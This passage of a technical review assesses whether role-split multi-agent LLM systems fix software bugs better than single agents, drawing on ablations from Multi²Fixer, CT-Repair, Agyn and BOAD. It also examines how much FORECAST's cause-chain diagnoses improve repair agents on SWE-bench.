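The Coordinator scores each candidate *c* with a sum of four numbers between 0 and 1:

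*S*(*c*) = *κ*(*c*) + *s*_ctx(*c*) + *s*_state(*c*) + *s*_rel(*c*)

Here *κ* is the share of Proposers that wrote a similar edit, and *s*_ctx measures whether the edit is consistent with the bug report and the nearby code. The other two measure whether it fits the edits already accepted and the hunks that depend on it. Suppose two Proposers wrongly make `parse_items` return a list with one empty string, and a third correctly makes it return an empty list. The wrong edit scores 2/3 for agreement and the right one scores 1/3, so the right edit wins only if it scores more than 1/3 higher on the other three measures combined. A clear statement in the bug report could make up that difference.

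Of the five systems, Multi²Fixer has the most direct test of a diagnosing role. Hu and colleagues removed the bug analysis and reran the system on 372 multi-hunk bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. They counted a bug as fixed if the patch passed the tests and they judged it correct after comparing it by hand with the developers' fix.

| Model | Fixed without bug analysis | Fixed with bug analysis | Gain |
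|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 89 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 129 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63 | 72 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 96 | 106 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 82 | 14 |

All five models improved, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The benchmark setup gave every version the function-level bug locations, so the gain can't come from finding the faulty function. The written analysis therefore seems to help, but the root cause may not account for the whole gain, because the analysis also contains a preliminary fix and the version without it did less work on each bug. Several of these models are old, and a stronger editing model might work out more of the analysis itself.

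Repairing hunks one at a time mattered more. When GPT-3.5 had to write the whole patch at once, Multi²Fixer fixed 52 bugs, compared with 89 for the full system.

### Three diagnoses of the same bug

A single diagnosing agent can be wrong, and writing more patches from its diagnosis won't correct the error. Huang, Xu and Zhang (2026) illustrate this in *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* with a null-pointer crash, which is Java's version of the shop bug. One patch adds a null check, another rewrites the condition, and a third calls a helper function that does the same check. The code differs, but all three patches are based on the diagnosis that a check is missing.

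The CT-Repair system has three agents diagnose each bug independently. One works mainly from the structure of the code, one mainly from a recording of what happened during the failing tests, and one from both. The raw recordings are far too long for a model to read. In a sample of 100 bugs, they averaged 2.38 million events, only 0.55% of which occurred in methods that the developers later changed. CT-Repair filters the recordings and lets the agents query what remains. One filter drops very simple methods, including those that only pass a call along. In a Java version of the shop program, it might drop the steps corresponding to `orders.py` and `basket.py`, and an agent would have to recover that part of the path from the source code.

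Each agent moves through three fixed states:

1. It studies the failure and forms a first idea of the root cause.
2. It collects evidence for or against that idea.
3. It writes a repair strategy, which names the methods to change and describes the changes.

In CT-Repair, the agent can stay in a state if its work there is incomplete. When it moves on, CT-Repair ends the conversation and starts the next state with a structured summary of the findings and open questions. This handoff within a single agent could lose details in the same way as a handoff between two agents. CT-Repair therefore stores the full history separately, and the agent can look up earlier records if the summary isn't enough.

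Only the diagnosing agents can use the query tools. The models that write the patches receive a root cause, a suggested change and the necessary information about the bug. Three models each write one patch per strategy, for up to nine patches across the three strategies. If none passes the tests, the results go back to the agent whose strategy scored best.

Huang and colleagues removed one part at a time on 395 bugs from Defects4J. The first row is the complete system.

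| Part removed | Bugs fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Agent that reads code structure | 215 | −30 |
| Agent that reads recordings | 231 | −14 |
| Agent that uses both | 223 | −22 |
| All code-structure data | 216 | −29 |
| All recordings | 224 | −21 |

Removing an agent probably also removes three of the nine initial patches, so those rows don't separate the effect of another diagnosis from that of more attempts. The last two rows help separate them. Without the code-structure data, CT-Repair could still write nine patches if all three agents kept running, yet it fixed almost as few bugs as it did without the code-structure agent. This suggests that the evidence matters more than the number of patches.

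There is also some evidence that the patch-writing models act on the diagnosis. For bugs in a single function, 30.7% of patch pairs written from the same agent's strategy were identical, compared with 22.8% of pairs written from different agents' strategies. On the full set of 854 bugs, the three agents' strategies led to correct fixes for 390, 350 and 377 bugs, and for 489 bugs combined. The combined total is higher partly because it includes three times as many first attempts as any one agent had.

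All these results assume "perfect fault localization", meaning that the system is told from the start which code is faulty. For the shop bug, CT-Repair would be told that the fault is in `parse_items`. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that CT-Repair may therefore do less well in practice than their results suggest. Multi²Fixer's main results rely on the same assumption. In a separate test on 79 security bugs, it fixed 24 when given the fault locations and 22 without them, but the number of multi-hunk bugs it fixed fell from five to three.

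### What the editing agent gets, and who checks the patch

| System | Roles | Handoff record | Editing agent's access to the original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIS | Custodian finds files, Manager plans, Developers edit, QA Engineers review | One task per file | Its whole file, but not the issue while editing |
| HyperAgent | Planner reasons, Navigator searches, Executor runs code, Editor edits | Message with Context and Request | Can search and open files |
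| iSWE | One agent locates, one edits | Locations, proposed edits and a final thought | The issue and selected code, with no search |
| Multi²Fixer | BugAnalyzer diagnoses, Coordinator selects, Proposers edit | Report with root cause, relevant code and preliminary fix | Nearby code, failing tests and the start of each error report |
| CT-Repair | Three agents diagnose, three models write patches | Root cause and suggested change | Information supplied about the bug, with no query tools |

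Li and colleagues observe that early multi-agent systems exchange information largely as text. The newer systems covered here still do, even when they arrange the text in fields. Most of these designs do not check whether the final patch follows the diagnosis.

In iSWE, an edit only has to compile. CT-Repair runs the tests and rates each strategy by the average score of its patches, so a patch that didn't follow its strategy but scored well would still raise that strategy's rating. HyperAgent's Planner reads summaries of the Editor's work and might notice an edit that doesn't match the plan, but Phan and colleagues describe no specific check for this.

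MAGIS and Multi²Fixer do compare the edit with the handoff record. In MAGIS, the QA Engineer checks each change against the task, which may not contain a diagnosis. In Multi²Fixer, the Coordinator checks candidate edits against the bug report. Another model can then rewrite the patch in response to compiler errors and failing tests, and Hu and colleagues describe no further comparison with the report. With GPT-3.5, Multi²Fixer fixed 89 multi-hunk bugs with these rewrites and 40 without them.

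Passing the tests is a poor substitute for such a check. Across all of Defects4J, 412 of Multi²Fixer's patches with GPT-3.5 passed the tests, but only 326 were judged correct when compared with the developers' fixes. For CT-Repair, 573 passed and 489 were judged correct.

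## Do role-split systems fix more bugs than single agents?

There is no good evidence that role-split systems reliably fix more bugs than single agents. When a team wins by a wide margin, something besides the role split has usually changed too, such as the model or the tools. In a controlled experiment that included bug repair, four team designs all scored slightly below a single agent. The best result for a team comes from a small model on recent, difficult issues, but giving a single agent better instructions produced about half of that gain.

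### What a fair comparison must hold constant

We can credit a gain to the split only if both systems match in everything else that affects the score. They need the same model, the same tools and the same reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Tools can matter more than any arrangement of agents. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave the same models different tools for 729 office tasks, such as updating records and ordering equipment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 32.9% of the tasks with a fixed catalog of operations and 72.7% with a terminal and a file system. If a role-split system has better tools than the system it is compared with, the tools could account for its whole lead.

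Teams also tend to do more work per task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, counted an average of 7.2 turns for single agents and between 11.4 and 44.3 for teams. Unless a study caps the work allowed per task, the single agent doesn't get an equal chance to run more searches and tests.

What the cap applies to also matters. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that a single agent in customer-service conversations read 57 tokens (fragments of words) for every token it wrote. A cap on all tokens therefore puts a team at a heavy disadvantage, because several agents read the same instructions and every reading counts. Yang and Shi capped only written tokens, so this repeated reading did not count toward the limit.

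A fair comparison also gives both systems the same number of attempts. CT-Repair writes up to nine patches for a bug before it returns to diagnosis, so it should be compared with a single agent that also gets nine tries. Yang and Shi cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) in which automatically designed teams usually did worse than one model that answered five times and kept the most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much.

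Differences in tuning are easier to overlook. Researchers have good reason to refine the instructions for their own system, while the baseline often runs with its default ones. A role-split system can then fix more bugs simply because its instructions are better.

### Agyn's lead over single agents

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a team of four agents modeled on a group of human developers. A researcher explores the code, identifies likely root causes and writes a task specification. An engineer edits the code and runs tests, and a reviewer approves the change or sends it back with comments. A manager decides who works next and instructs each agent. The agents don't message each other directly, so the researcher's diagnosis reaches the engineer only through the manager or what the team has written on GitHub.

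Benkovich and Valkov compare their team of agents with three single-agent results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The issue counts below are converted from their percentages.

| System | Model and reasoning effort | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agyn | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, medium | 72.2% (361 issues) |
| OpenHands | GPT-5, effort not stated | 71.8% (359 issues) |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.2, high | 71.8% (359 issues) |
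| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5, medium | 65.0% (325 issues) |

The paper's abstract gives Agyn's score as 72.4%, which is one more issue. Its main claim rests on the last row, where Agyn leads by 36 issues. That is too many to put down to luck, but the two systems differ in much more than the number of agents:

- Agyn's engineer and reviewer use GPT-5-Codex, a model specialized for code. The baseline uses GPT-5 throughout.
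- Each Agyn agent has its own environment, with a package manager and GitHub tools. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line.
- Agyn's reviewer can keep sending a patch back until it is satisfied, so the engineer gets repeated chances to correct it.
- When technical failures interrupted a run, Benkovich and Valkov let the team continue from where it had stopped. They also told the agents to give less weight to automated checks that were failing for unrelated reasons.
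- The paper gives no token counts or costs, so Agyn may have used several times as much computation.

The GitHub tools could also let an agent look up the real developers' fixes, which are public there. A strict comparison would have to rule this out.

The OpenHands result makes it even harder to attribute Agyn's score to its team structure. OpenHands ran GPT-5 as a single agent and resolved 34 more issues than mini-SWE-agent did with GPT-5 at medium effort. A richer scaffold, perhaps with a higher effort setting, can therefore close nearly the whole gap between mini-SWE-agent and Agyn without a researcher, a reviewer or a manager. Agyn resolved only two more issues than OpenHands, which is well within the standard error of about ten issues for a score near 72%.

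Benkovich and Valkov advise caution about small differences on the leaderboard. They show that a team of agents can match good single agents on this benchmark, but they didn't rerun the system without the researcher agent or test GPT-5-Codex alone in the same environment. Either test would provide much stronger evidence about the effect of splitting roles than the comparison with mini-SWE-agent does.

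### BOAD: searching for a better team

People designed the roles in Agyn and the five systems of the previous section. In *BOAD*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspected that roles that make sense to people may suit language models poorly, and built a program to search for better ones.

The search treats the choice of sub-agents as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull costs money and gives information about one machine, so the gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. In BOAD, each "machine" is a candidate sub-agent with its own role and instructions, and a pull means putting it on a team. The search works as follows:

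1. Claude 4 writes an initial set of candidates. Trial runs then refine the description of what each one needs as input and gives back.
2. At the start of each round, BOAD may add a new candidate. With *m* candidates already in the set, the probability is *θ* / (*θ* + *m*), where *θ* is a fixed number, so additions become rarer as the set grows.
3. BOAD picks the three candidates with the highest selection scores and creates a main agent to coordinate them.
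4. The team attempts issues from a set of 12, one from each project in SWE-bench Verified.
5. A language model reads the record of each run and judges whether each sub-agent helped. The share of runs in which it helped is its result for the round.

The selection score in round *t* is

*μ* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *μ* is the candidate's average result so far and *n* is the number of times BOAD has selected it. Suppose that in round 10 one candidate has averaged 0.7 over six selections and another has averaged 0.5 over two. Their scores are about 1.58 and 2.02, so BOAD prefers the second, because it knows so little about it. A candidate that BOAD has never tried gets an infinite score and goes straight onto a team.

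Judging each sub-agent separately prevents a useless one from getting credit for its teammates' work. Xu and colleagues' system solved 60 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Live when they picked the final pair of sub-agents by helpfulness, but only 46 when they picked the pair by the success rate of its teams.

In the main comparison, every version used Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, in the SWE-agent scaffold. Xu and colleagues tested the version with tuned instructions on Live only.

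| Version | Verified (500 issues) | Live (300 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, default instructions | 249 | 37 |
| Single agent, tuned instructions | | 49 |
| Team with hand-designed sub-agents | 237 | 42 |
| Team from an evolutionary search | 230 | 51 |
| Team from BOAD | 266 | 60 |

This is a much fairer test than Agyn's because the model and basic tools were the same, and BOAD used about as many tokens as the single agent on Verified and roughly a quarter fewer on Live. The hand-designed team did slightly worse than the single agent on Verified and slightly better on Live, which is discouraging for anyone who expects an improvement from designing a "diagnoser" and a "patcher" by hand.

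BOAD solved 17 more issues than the default single agent on Verified. The paper calls this a 13.4% gain, but its results show a gain of 3.4 percentage points, or about 7% in relative terms. On Live, the gain was 23 issues, from 37 to 60.

A single agent with tuned instructions achieved about half of BOAD's improvement on Live. Xu and colleagues had Claude 4 rewrite the agent's instructions over ten rounds, testing each version on the same 12 issues that BOAD used. This raised the agent's score from 37 to 49. BOAD's remaining lead of 11 issues is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 9 if the two results are treated as independent.

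The other versions Xu and colleagues tried give more reason for doubt. Teams with one, three and four sub-agents solved 49, 49 and 50 issues, and a team with five solved 41. The winning pair solved only 50 when its main agent had general instructions instead of ones written for that pair. So most of these teams did about as well as the tuned single agent, and only one version did clearly better. Since 60 is the best of several results on the same issues, it probably overstates BOAD's performance a little.

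The sub-agents also helped a different model, though less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41 issues on Live by itself and 49 with BOAD's pair of sub-agents. That comparison didn't include a tuned single agent, so better instructions might explain all eight additional fixes.

### Controlled comparisons in other settings

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-v3.1 in seven agent frameworks, with a limit of 100 steps per task. It classes two of them, AgentOrchestra and OWL, as multi-agent systems. On program repair, only some of the seven frameworks fixed about half of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite.

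The gap between single-agent and multi-agent frameworks was clearer on other coding tasks. In vulnerability detection, the two multi-agent frameworks identified 44% and 57% of the flaws in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), while the single-agent frameworks identified between 59% and 78%. In software development, both multi-agent frameworks had a quality score of 0.36. Four of the single-agent frameworks scored between 0.39 and 0.47, while the fifth, SE-Agent, began at 0.46 but fell to 0.15 after two further rounds of revising its own work. Yin and colleagues left each framework with its default tools and did not equalize token use, so the results compare whole products and don't isolate the effect of team structure.

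Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of team structure. They tested nine models on six kinds of task. Every design had the same tools and instructions, and total budgets were matched, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than a single agent. For bug repair, they tested eight of the models on 20 SWE-bench Verified issues each.

| Design | How the agents work together | Issues resolved |
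|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 52.2% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator assigns work, and agents also message each other | 51.1% |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns work and combines the results | 50.6% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate until they agree | 49.4% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a last step joins their answers | 44.4% |

In 160 attempts per design, the hybrid team solved about two fewer issues than the single agent, and the independent team about 12 fewer. The smaller differences could be due to chance. The designs differ in which agents communicate with each other, so comparing them doesn't test whether it helps to have one agent diagnose the bug and another patch it. The result is evidence against the idea that adding agents helps by itself, but a well-designed handoff between diagnosis and patching might do better than any of these designs.

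The effects were much larger on other tasks. In financial analysis, the centralized team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could examine company filings, news and business operations at the same time. In PlanCraft, a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than the single agent, and the independent team scored 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. Crafting an object in PlanCraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a team used its budget on messages about those steps.

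Tracing a bug looks more like the second case. In the shop program, someone has to follow the `None` back from `invoice.py` before deciding what `parse_items` should return. A planner and an executor take turns on one chain of reasoning, so splitting the work doesn't save time the way parallel research does. Kim and colleagues explain the losses on SWE-bench differently. They classify its tasks as fairly easy to divide and attribute the losses to the single agents' already high scores.

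That explanation comes from their best-known result, a threshold at about 45%. They fitted a statistical model to 260 combinations of task, language model and design. In simplified form, the part of the formula that depends on the number of agents *n* is

(0.040 − 0.236 *P*) × log(1 + *n*)

where *P* is the single agent's score on a standardized scale, with 0 as the average. The bracket reaches zero at *P* = 0.170, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. Below that score, the formula predicts that more agents help. Above it, they do harm, presumably because the single agent makes fewer mistakes for a team to catch while the cost of coordination remains.

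The true crossing point could be far from 45%, because the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 term is also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues account for the similarity of results on the same benchmark, and they describe it only as a directional pattern.

They checked the threshold against 16 pairs of models and benchmarks, on software engineering and command-line tasks, and it predicted the right direction in 15. But as Yang and Shi point out, this check compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. Picking the best of four makes it easier for a team to win below the threshold, though it also makes the losses above it more convincing. The samples are also small, so a single agent can score high by getting lucky on its 20 issues. The team then looks worse by comparison, and the data can show a decline even where teams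 make no difference.

BOAD's results fit the rule's direction but not its threshold. Its gain was larger on Live, where the single agent solved 12.3%, than on Verified, where the single agent solved 49.8%. The rule predicts a loss on Verified, but BOAD still outperformed the single agent there.

Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. Their multi-agent team had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that carried out the orchestrator's instructions, and a policy advisor. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent (95% interval: 12 to 44 points lower). It also scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain. Without a token cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single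 agent's typical number of tokens.

Those numbers probably overstate the harm of splitting roles because, as Yang and Shi disclose, the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools. About three quarters of its orders to change data were not carried out exactly as written. The researchers had prepared a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. A planner that doesn't know what its executor can do will write poor instructions in any domain, so the study mainly shows the effect of a bad handoff and is weaker evidence about handoffs in general.

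Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams on multi-hop questions, which require a model to connect several facts, and gave both the same number of thinking tokens. According to Yang and Shi's summary, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that uses its context perfectly is at least as efficient with information as any team. For example, a planner writes the handoff record from its own context, so the executor can't learn anything about the failure from the record that wasn't already in the planner's context.

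Specialized instructions don't require separate agents either. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent choosing from a library of instructions, called "skills", can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. The agent starts choosing badly when the library grows too large, especially if the skills are similar. A repair agent with separate skills for reproducing, diagnosing and patching a bug should be well below that limit.

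### Long tasks and crowded contexts

The obvious objection to Tran and Kiela is that no real model uses its context perfectly, which is the usual argument for giving the executor a clean context. If that is right, splitting the roles should help most on long tasks, and a benchmark of mostly short tasks would miss the benefit.

BOAD has the most relevant evidence. On Verified, the single agent's longest input averaged 34,600 tokens per issue, and BOAD reduced this by 12%. On Live, the average was 49,000 tokens, and BOAD reduced it by 25%. BOAD's gain in resolved issues was also larger on Live. We would expect this pattern if crowded contexts were the problem, but the Live issues are also newer and harder for the model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

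Xu and colleagues also read runs in which the single agent and the team had different outcomes. The single agent often wrote very long patches with unrelated edits that could break passing tests. When a fix needed changes in several places, it tended to miss some or edit the wrong ones. The team's patches were shorter, and its locating agent searched the repository thoroughly before any agent edited the code. In the shop program, such a search might find `shipping.py` before the executor decides to add a guard in `invoice.py`.

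The same runs also include a minority of cases in which the team failed and the single agent succeeded, because the main agent accepted a sub-agent's mistake as fact and built on it. Xu and colleagues designed BOAD on the premise that an editor needs to know which line to change but not how an earlier step found it. That is true unless the line is wrong, in which case the editor lacks the search history that would have exposed the mistake.

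SWE-Edit gained 2.1 points on Verified, which also supports keeping irrelevant text out of the main agent's context. Its main agent still did the diagnosis, so a team can get some of this benefit without moving diagnosis to a separate agent.

A single agent can also manage its own context. Agyn saves any command output longer than 50,000 tokens to a file, which its agents then search, and it summarizes old parts of a conversation once they grow too long. Summarizing can lose details, though the saved files keep the full output. Neither feature requires four agents, so the evidence for splitting long tasks among agents would be much stronger if a team beat a single agent that had both.

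### What a few points on SWE-bench can show

Most differences in bug repair between role-split systems and single agents are too small for SWE-bench to measure reliably. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about ten issues, or two percentage points, and on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro it is still a little under two points. Running the same system several times shows how much its results vary, but doesn't remove the effect of chance in which issues the benchmark contains.

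The tests are another source of error. OpenAI, which released Verified, reported flaws in it in 2026. If the test results were wrong for 1% of the issues, that would affect five patches, which is more than Agyn's lead over OpenHands.

Such errors don't affect every system equally or cancel out, because different systems write different kinds of patch. Benkovich and Valkov report that their team of agents often did more than an issue asked for, such as adding tests or tidying related code, and that some of its patches worked but differed from the expected solution. In Xu and colleagues' study, it was the single agent that made excessive edits. A test that is too strict about changes outside the bug would therefore penalize the team in the first study and the single agent in the second.

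Many of the issues come from projects that depend on outdated versions of Python or other packages, and Agyn's agents sometimes spent so much effort getting the code to run that they never returned to the bug. A scaffold that comes with a working environment avoids this problem, so it can score higher without being any better at diagnosis.

The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. A model that has memorized a fix can write the patch without diagnosing the bug, so a separate planner adds nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified but only 13.7% of SWE-bench-Live, whose newer issues are less likely to be in the training data. Harder issues may account for part of that gap. SWE-bench Pro's detailed task descriptions also leave a planner less to find out.

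Researchers could learn more from the same benchmarks by publishing which issues each system solved. Suppose a team and a single agent attempt the 500 issues of Verified, and 35 are solved only by the team and 25 only by the single agent. The team leads by ten issues, or two percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is about eight issues (the square root of 60), so the lead could be luck. The 60 issues are more useful than the totals because someone can read those runs to check whether the team found a cause that the single agent missed or just wrote a patch that suited the tests.

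## Which parts of a written diagnosis does the patching agent use?

Keeping the patching agent the same and changing only the diagnosis it receives shows more about what the diagnosis contributes than comparing a team of agents with a single agent, which changes too many things at once. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) changed only the diagnosis in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, using FORECAST, a program that diagnoses a bug without a language model and adds the result to the bug report. With the diagnosis added, the share of bugs that repair agents fixed rose by over 20 percentage points. To find out which parts mattered, Smytzek and colleagues then scrambled the diagnosis, cut it down and swapped it for another bug's.

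FORECAST serves as the planner here, and its diagnosis is the handoff record. Most of the agents that receive the diagnosis can still search the code and investigate themselves, so they have much more freedom than Aider's editor or iSWE's editing agent.

### How FORECAST builds a diagnosis

FORECAST needs at least one test that fails because of the bug and some tests that pass. It compares what the program does in each.

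1. It runs the failing tests and the passing tests that share code with them. During each run it records small facts, such as whether a condition was true, whether a function returned `None`, or where the program used a variable it had set earlier.
2. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls, so that it can compare the same call in failing and passing runs.
3. At each call, it picks the fact that best separates the failing runs from the passing ones, or a combination of facts joined by "and" or "or". It also notes any function that only failing runs called.
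4. It drops weak facts and duplicates, keeps at most ten, and lists them in the order in which they happened.

Smytzek and colleagues call the resulting list a cause chain. To decide how well a fact separates the runs, FORECAST uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the observations from failing runs in which the fact holds, and FN counts those in which it doesn't. FP and TN are the same two counts for passing runs. A score of 1 means the fact holds in every failing observation and no passing one. Despite the name "cause chain", FORECAST doesn't check that one fact causes the next, or that the failure would disappear without the first.

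### A worked example

Smytzek and colleagues illustrate the method with a small calculator program. Its subtraction code, on line 19 of `arithmetic.py`, contains a plus sign where there should be a minus. The program therefore works out 2 − 3 as 5, and 2 × (1 − 1) as 4. Those two tests fail and seven others pass. FORECAST finds 19 candidate causes, but only four reach the minimum score of 0.6. Slightly shortened, the chain is:

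```
1. token == "+" is False            parse.py:66        0.61
2. parse_add_sub() returns a value  parse.py:69        0.61
3. Mul.evaluate() calls Sub.evaluate();
   no passing run does this         arithmetic.py      0.66
4. self.left, set on line 8,
   is used on line 24               arithmetic.py      1.00
```

All four facts come from the test 2 × (1 − 1). The parser reads the part in brackets, doesn't find a plus sign (step 1) and returns a subtraction (step 2). The multiplication then calls the subtraction to get its result (step 3), which runs the faulty code. One of the two failing tests makes this call and none of the seven passing tests does, so the score is (1 × 7 − 0 × 1) / √(1 × 2 × 7 × 8), or about 0.66.

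Step 4 has a perfect score but is almost irrelevant. It reflects that the multiplication has a plain number on its left in the failing test and a sum in the passing test (1 + 2) × 3. The chain omits the faulty line because the test 1 − 0 also runs it and still passes, as adding zero gives the same answer as subtracting it. The chain still leads to the right function, but it has no instruction to replace the plus sign.

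FORECAST adds the chain of causes to the end of the bug report. It lists each cause's file, line and score, with the words "LEADS TO" between causes, and includes no advice on how to use this information.

### What five agents did with the chain

Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite with five agents and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen3.5 27B. Each agent attempted every issue with each model, once with the chain and once without, for 6,000 attempts in total. The agents were mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent, Agentless, AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent. AutoCodeRover searches for classes and methods by name before it writes a patch, and RepairAgent alternates between forming hypotheses about the bug and running tests.

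| Agent | Haiku 4.5, without → with chain | Qwen3.5, without → with chain |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 168 → 201 | 121 → 196 |
| SWE-agent | 160 → 214 | 69 → 163 |
| AutoCodeRover | 179 → 210 | 133 → 193 |
| RepairAgent | 133 → 268 | 50 → 170 |
| Agentless | 87 → 170 | 95 → 120 |
| All attempts | 48.5% → 70.9% | 31.2% → 56.1% |

These gains are far larger than most of the differences between teams and single agents, and they are too large to be luck. Smytzek and colleagues ran every Qwen3.5 combination three times, and the totals for each combination differed by at most seven issues.

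FORECAST gets its chains from the benchmark's hidden tests, so the agents may have improved because the chains leaked information from those tests. RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover provide a check on this because they could run the hidden tests even without the chain. Both still improved when given it, RepairAgent more than any other agent. Those tests also decide the score, so these two agents' totals aren't comparable with the others'.

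The chains also helped when they didn't point to the right file. Only 55% of them included a cause in a file that the developers had changed. With Haiku 4.5, the agents gained 23.7 points on the issues with those chains and 20.7 points on the rest.

### Taking the diagnosis apart

Smytzek and colleagues tested what the agents used by replacing the chain with other text and rerunning mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5. This agent never sees the hidden tests, so the added text was its only source of information about them.

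| Text added to the bug report | Issues resolved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 |
| The chain of another bug in the same project | 119 |
| Only the locations in the chain | 125 |
| The ten functions most associated with the failing tests | 126 |
| The same causes in random order | 150 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 |
| The full chain | 198 |
| The full chain, the failing tests and their output | 234 |

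The figures for no added text and for the full chain are averages of three runs, and the others are from single runs. The three lowest results with added text are too close to the baseline to distinguish, but the increases to 150, 198 and 234 are well beyond the usual variation.

A chain for the shop bug helps show what each version leaves out. FORECAST might produce something like this:

```
1. text == "" is True           parser.py
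2. parse_items() returns None   parser.py
3. items is None                invoice.py
```

A chain from another bug didn't help, even though it had the same format and about the same length. The handoff record therefore has to be about the failure being repaired. A longer report or a section headed "Failure Diagnosis" doesn't by itself lead agents to fix more bugs.

The locations alone provided only 9% of the full chain's gain. In the shop program, they would be two places in `parser.py` and one in `invoice.py`, with no mention of the empty order or the `None`. A planner that hands over only a list of suspicious files leaves out most of what makes its diagnosis useful. However, only 12% of FORECAST's chains included a line that the developers' fix changed, so this result doesn't show that knowing the correct place to edit is useless.

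In random order, the same causes provided 40% of the gain. The order probably helps the agent tell a cause from its consequences. If `parse_items` returns `None` before `items` is `None` in the invoice code, the bad value must have come from the parser, and a guard in `total` is too late. The random version also left out the words "LEADS TO", but the ordered chain did just as well (197 issues) when Smytzek and colleagues replaced them with "THEN". So the order matters, but a record doesn't need to include proof that each step caused the next.

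The failing tests and their output also provided 40% of the gain, but apparently by supplying different information. The patching agent resolved 32 more issues with them than with the bug report alone, and about 36 more when they were added to the full chain. If the chain had already contained this information, the second gain should have been much smaller. A test includes the correct result, such as an invoice total of 0, while a chain records only how the failing run went wrong, so the handoff record should contain both.

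RepairAgent showed the same pattern with Qwen3.5. It resolved 173 issues on average with the full chain and 52 without it. It resolved 96 with the causes in random order, 66 with only the locations, and 54 with another bug's chain.

### The fixes that agents lost, and the limits of the test

Smytzek and colleagues read all 48 runs in the main experiment in which an agent failed with the chain on an issue it had fixed without it. In 758 other runs, the agent fixed an issue with the chain that it had failed to fix without it.

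- In 15 runs, the agent fixed only part of the problem, such as one of two affected methods.
- In 13, it produced no patch.
- In 8, it changed the right place in the wrong way.
- In 7, it changed a different place from the developers.
- In 3, an unreliable test failed for reasons unrelated to the patch.

Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since two runs of the same setup often solve slightly different sets of issues. But the partial fixes suggest a weakness. Half or more of the issues had only one failing test, so their chains described a single route to the failure. If a second method contains the same mistake and no test reaches it, the chain can't include that method. An agent that relies on the chain may then stop after the first fix. A planner could prevent this by searching for the same mistake elsewhere, as iSWE's localization agent did when it found the second faulty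 class in RocketMQ.

In 28 of these 48 runs, the chain included a file that the developers had changed, which is about the usual share.

Patches that passed the tests usually weren't symptom patches. One of the researchers compared 100 passing patches with the developers' fixes and judged that 88 behaved the same way, while the other 12 missed part of what the developers intended. The comparison wasn't blind, because the researcher knew which patches came from runs with the chain.

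In practice, someone has to write a test that reproduces the bug before FORECAST can start, and a test based on a vague report may lead to a worse chain than the developers' own test does. FORECAST also needed a median of 40 minutes of computing time per bug. Smytzek and colleagues rebuilt AutoCodeRover from its published description and converted RepairAgent from Java to Python, so the experiment didn't test either original program. With these two programs excluded, the share of resolved issues still rose from 46.1% to 65.0% with Haiku 4.5 and from 31.7% to 53.2% with Qwen3.5.

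Both models are small by current standards and ran with extended reasoning turned off. A stronger model might work out more of the chain itself and so benefit less from being given it. The tests with altered chains used only Qwen3.5 and two agents.

Some evidence suggests that tests written by the agent can be good enough. *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) describes DAIRA, which records what happens when SWE-agent runs its own reproduction scripts and turns the recordings into reports for the agent. When DAIRA and ordinary SWE-agent edited the same files, DAIRA resolved 79.1% of the issues with DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 73.2% for SWE-agent. With Gemini 3 Flash, DAIRA resolved 80.9% and SWE-agent 78.2%. Finding the right file can't explain these gains, although the two agents may have edited different functions within the same file.

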